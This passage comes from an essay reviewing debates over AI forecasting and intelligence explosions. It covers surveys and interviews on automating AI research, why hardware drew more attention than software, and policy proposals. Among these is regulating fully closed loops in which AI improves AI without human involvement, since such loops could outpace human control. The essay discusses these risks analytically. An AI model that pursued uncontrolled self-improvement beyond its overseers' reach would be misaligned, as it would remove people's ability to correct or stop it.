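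Others think, with some reason, that step 6, the effect on society, now gets too little careful work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) observes that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but rarely about how difficult it would be to build the technologies they expect from it. Epoch proposes that researchers choose a specific technology, state what they assume about the AI, and estimate how long the AI would need to develop it. Its best precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, made 41 years before a rocket got there, though Epoch admits to choosing examples that worked.

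### Whether the disagreement is about technology at all

Fisher and Severini describe the debate differently. They divide the participants into skeptics and "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to change society profoundly. In their view, the two camps differ mostly in how they think about history and technological change. They concentrate on three questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technological progress follows over the long run.

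They trace the transformationalists' view of history to well before computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams generalized from the growth of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration". He later applied it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

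This is an interpretation of influential texts, not a count of what people discuss. It dates from January 2025, before most of the measurements that people now argue over. It also conflicts with Smith's account less than it seems to, since people may discuss only self-improvement and still reach different answers because they hold different views of history.

Fisher and Severini's account fits the older debate better than the present one. As they would predict, the two 2026 calculations of the feedback loop's strength differ mainly over the path of progress, specifically whether AI will keep taking over research tasks at its recent pace. But other disagreements are about facts, such as how fast software efficiency is growing, and AI companies could largely settle them by publishing their figures.

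### Software as a single number

The newer work discusses software far more than Kurzweil's did, but most of it still represents software with a single number, its efficiency. Tadepalli adds a second number, for capability. None of these models describes how the software works or what the next improvement would be.

The models don't distinguish between different ways of doubling efficiency. Suppose one company doubles its efficiency by removing bad text from its training data, while another does so with a new network design. The first company may soon run out of bad text to remove, while the second company's design may bring larger gains each time it buys more chips, as happened with the transformer. A forecaster who sees only that efficiency doubled can't tell which company will find the next doubling easier.

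A forecasting model can work well without identifying where the next improvements will come from. People who extended Moore's law predicted the price of computing quite accurately for decades without knowing how engineers would make the next generation of transistors. But they had a long and precise record to extend, whereas the record for language models covers about a decade, and estimates of the yearly gain still differ widely. The complaint that forecasters neglect software is therefore narrower than it was in 2000. They have largely established, at least roughly, how fast software has been improving, but they can say much less about where the next improvements would come from.

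### What AI researchers think of the argument

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, and one of its questions is about the intelligence explosion. Respondents consider the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median respondent gave this argument "about an even chance" of being broadly correct.

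Researchers did not dismiss the idea, even in 2022. But the argument assumes that AI already does nearly all research. Someone could think the argument almost certainly correct and still expect that nobody will write the necessary software for a century. The researchers' answers are evidence about whether improvements would accelerate, but they provide almost none about how machines would become able to make those improvements.

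For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen broadly expected AI to become very good at programming, then take on parts of research, and finally complete whole research projects by itself. One said a model that is really good at coding is already almost very good at machine-learning research. The researchers disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

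These interviews come closer to the software question than the surveys do, but the sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. People who think the subject is silly were probably less likely to accept. Academics and company researchers may have split because company staff know more, because they have more reason to believe in their products, or because believers take jobs at AI companies.

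### Why software got less attention

The simplest explanation for the early neglect of software is that nobody knew what to say about it. Anyone who could have explained in 2005 how intelligent software would work would have been a long way towards building it. Kurzweil did propose a method, scanning the brain, but the successful systems were not built that way. Chalmers's remark that nobody had come close to the right algorithms is good evidence for this explanation, since he made it while defending the forecast.

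There is also strong evidence that people discussed hardware because it was easier to measure. Kurzweil could look up the speeds and prices of old computers, but Ho and his colleagues did not publish their study of language-model software until 2024. Once they had a measure, forecasters began using it. (AI was also becoming useful in research during those years, so the new measurements may not deserve all the credit.)

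Secrecy explains well what is missing today. Smith says that deciding how much of METR's redacted report on Anthropic to believe takes a lot of guesswork. Field and colleagues found that 17 of their 25 interviewees expected companies and governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced programming or research abilities for their own use. In 12 interviews, people mentioned the advantage a company would lose by giving such a system to competitors. But secrecy can't explain the debate of 2005, when companies had no such software to hide. It also limits what outsiders can find out more than what they choose to talk about. Since the companies began publishing charts of how much research AI does, outsiders have mostly argued about that.

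Walsh thought this might be because so many participants came from outside AI research. The symposium on Chalmers's article gives that explanation some support. AI researchers wrote eight of the 26 commentaries, and three of those eight concentrated on whether machines could design better machines, compared with one of the other 18. These numbers are small, and most of the AI researchers also wrote about something else. Kurzweil's commentary, for example, was mainly about consciousness.

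Chalmers also remarked that most discussion since Good's article had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He suspected that academics stayed away because the idea seemed so speculative. That has changed, and a shortage of AI researchers does not explain any faults in the present debate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

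Audiences probably prefer consequences to mechanisms, but the evidence is thin. One example is the press coverage of the 2023 edition of AI Impacts' survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,778 researchers for the survey, which they describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The article also said the survey itself might have been biased towards alarm. The coverage is consistent with the idea that newspapers choose the most dramatic number available, but it doesn't show that readers would have ignored an article about algorithms.

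Grba (2025) offers a less flattering explanation in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blaming speculation about AI on the vagueness of the field's basic theory, the worldviews of the people involved, and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI. Eden's difficulties support the point about vagueness. The charge of opportunism is harder to establish. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without company ties are just as worried. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the worry, but it doesn't rule out that some of them find it useful.

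### Whether one subject crowds out another

Walsh called talk about immortality a distraction. Critics still use the word, but now for talk about extinction. They generally argue that every newspaper column about extinction takes space from present harms such as plagiarism. Ball (2026) titled his article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He also argued that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on its future.

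Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines that warned of catastrophe, described AI's immediate effects on society, or described its possible benefits. The warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. People were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

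This is good evidence that readers can be concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about another. It supports a reply to Walsh only by analogy, because the experiments did not involve software or immortality and measured what people said shortly after reading some headlines. An effect on the profession would work differently, because it is harder to work on two things at once than to worry about both. A researcher who spends a year writing about personal identity does not spend that year on learning algorithms, and a journal issue has a limited number of pages.

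The total amount of research can grow, so work on one topic need not displace work on another. McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett both told Chalmers that other topics were more important, and McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. If there were even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which would still leave millions free to think about the environment. The same reply applies to the split between work on consequences and work on software. There is more writing about both in 2026 than in 2010, and interest in the consequences is one reason people fund measurements of the software.

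### Making policy before the mechanism is clear

The complaint depends on the assumption that the software question comes first and that discussion of society can wait. This order makes sense for scientific understanding, but governments may not have time to follow it. The surest way to find out whether AI can set off an intelligence explosion is to automate AI research and see what happens, and by then it would be too late to start writing laws.

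The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) makes a related argument in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, although he is broadly sympathetic to skepticism about imminent superintelligence. He knows of no decisive skeptical argument, so he thinks skeptics must allow that the forecasters might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He adds that the best skeptical arguments dispute only speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower and its effects more gradual than the forecasters expect, but they don't deny that AI is heading in the direction the forecasters describe.

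Williams also thinks the record on AI's abilities should make skeptics cautious. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July of that year. One such surprise proves little about an intelligence explosion, which is a much larger claim, but it shows that experienced forecasters can be badly wrong about how soon software will acquire an ability.

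His point about direction is right, but it gives policymakers less guidance than it may seem to. Governments have adapted to many technologies that changed society over 40 years. They would need quite different plans for the same change in four, so a dispute only about speed can still affect what governments should do. Smith's doubts are useful here, since some measures would be worth taking at either speed. For example, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing AI development, in case governments need them.

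The choice between policies can also depend on what drives an intelligence explosion. If it needed a stream of new chips, governments could slow it by controlling chip factories. Those controls would do little to slow an explosion driven by better software running on chips that companies already own. Anyone who skipped the technical argument would therefore have to guess which kind of explosion their policy should prepare for.

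Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is anywhere near, bases his policy proposal on how one would work. In a September comment on Anthropic's figures, he distinguished handing a task to AI from automating it, and automating many tasks from making faster progress. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he suggests that regulators focus on fully closed loops, in which AI improves AI with no people involved. He thinks such a loop may be a better target for the law than the amount of compute a company uses. Regulators would still have to decide when a loop counts as closed, which would require knowing which parts of the research the software does and where people can still stop it.
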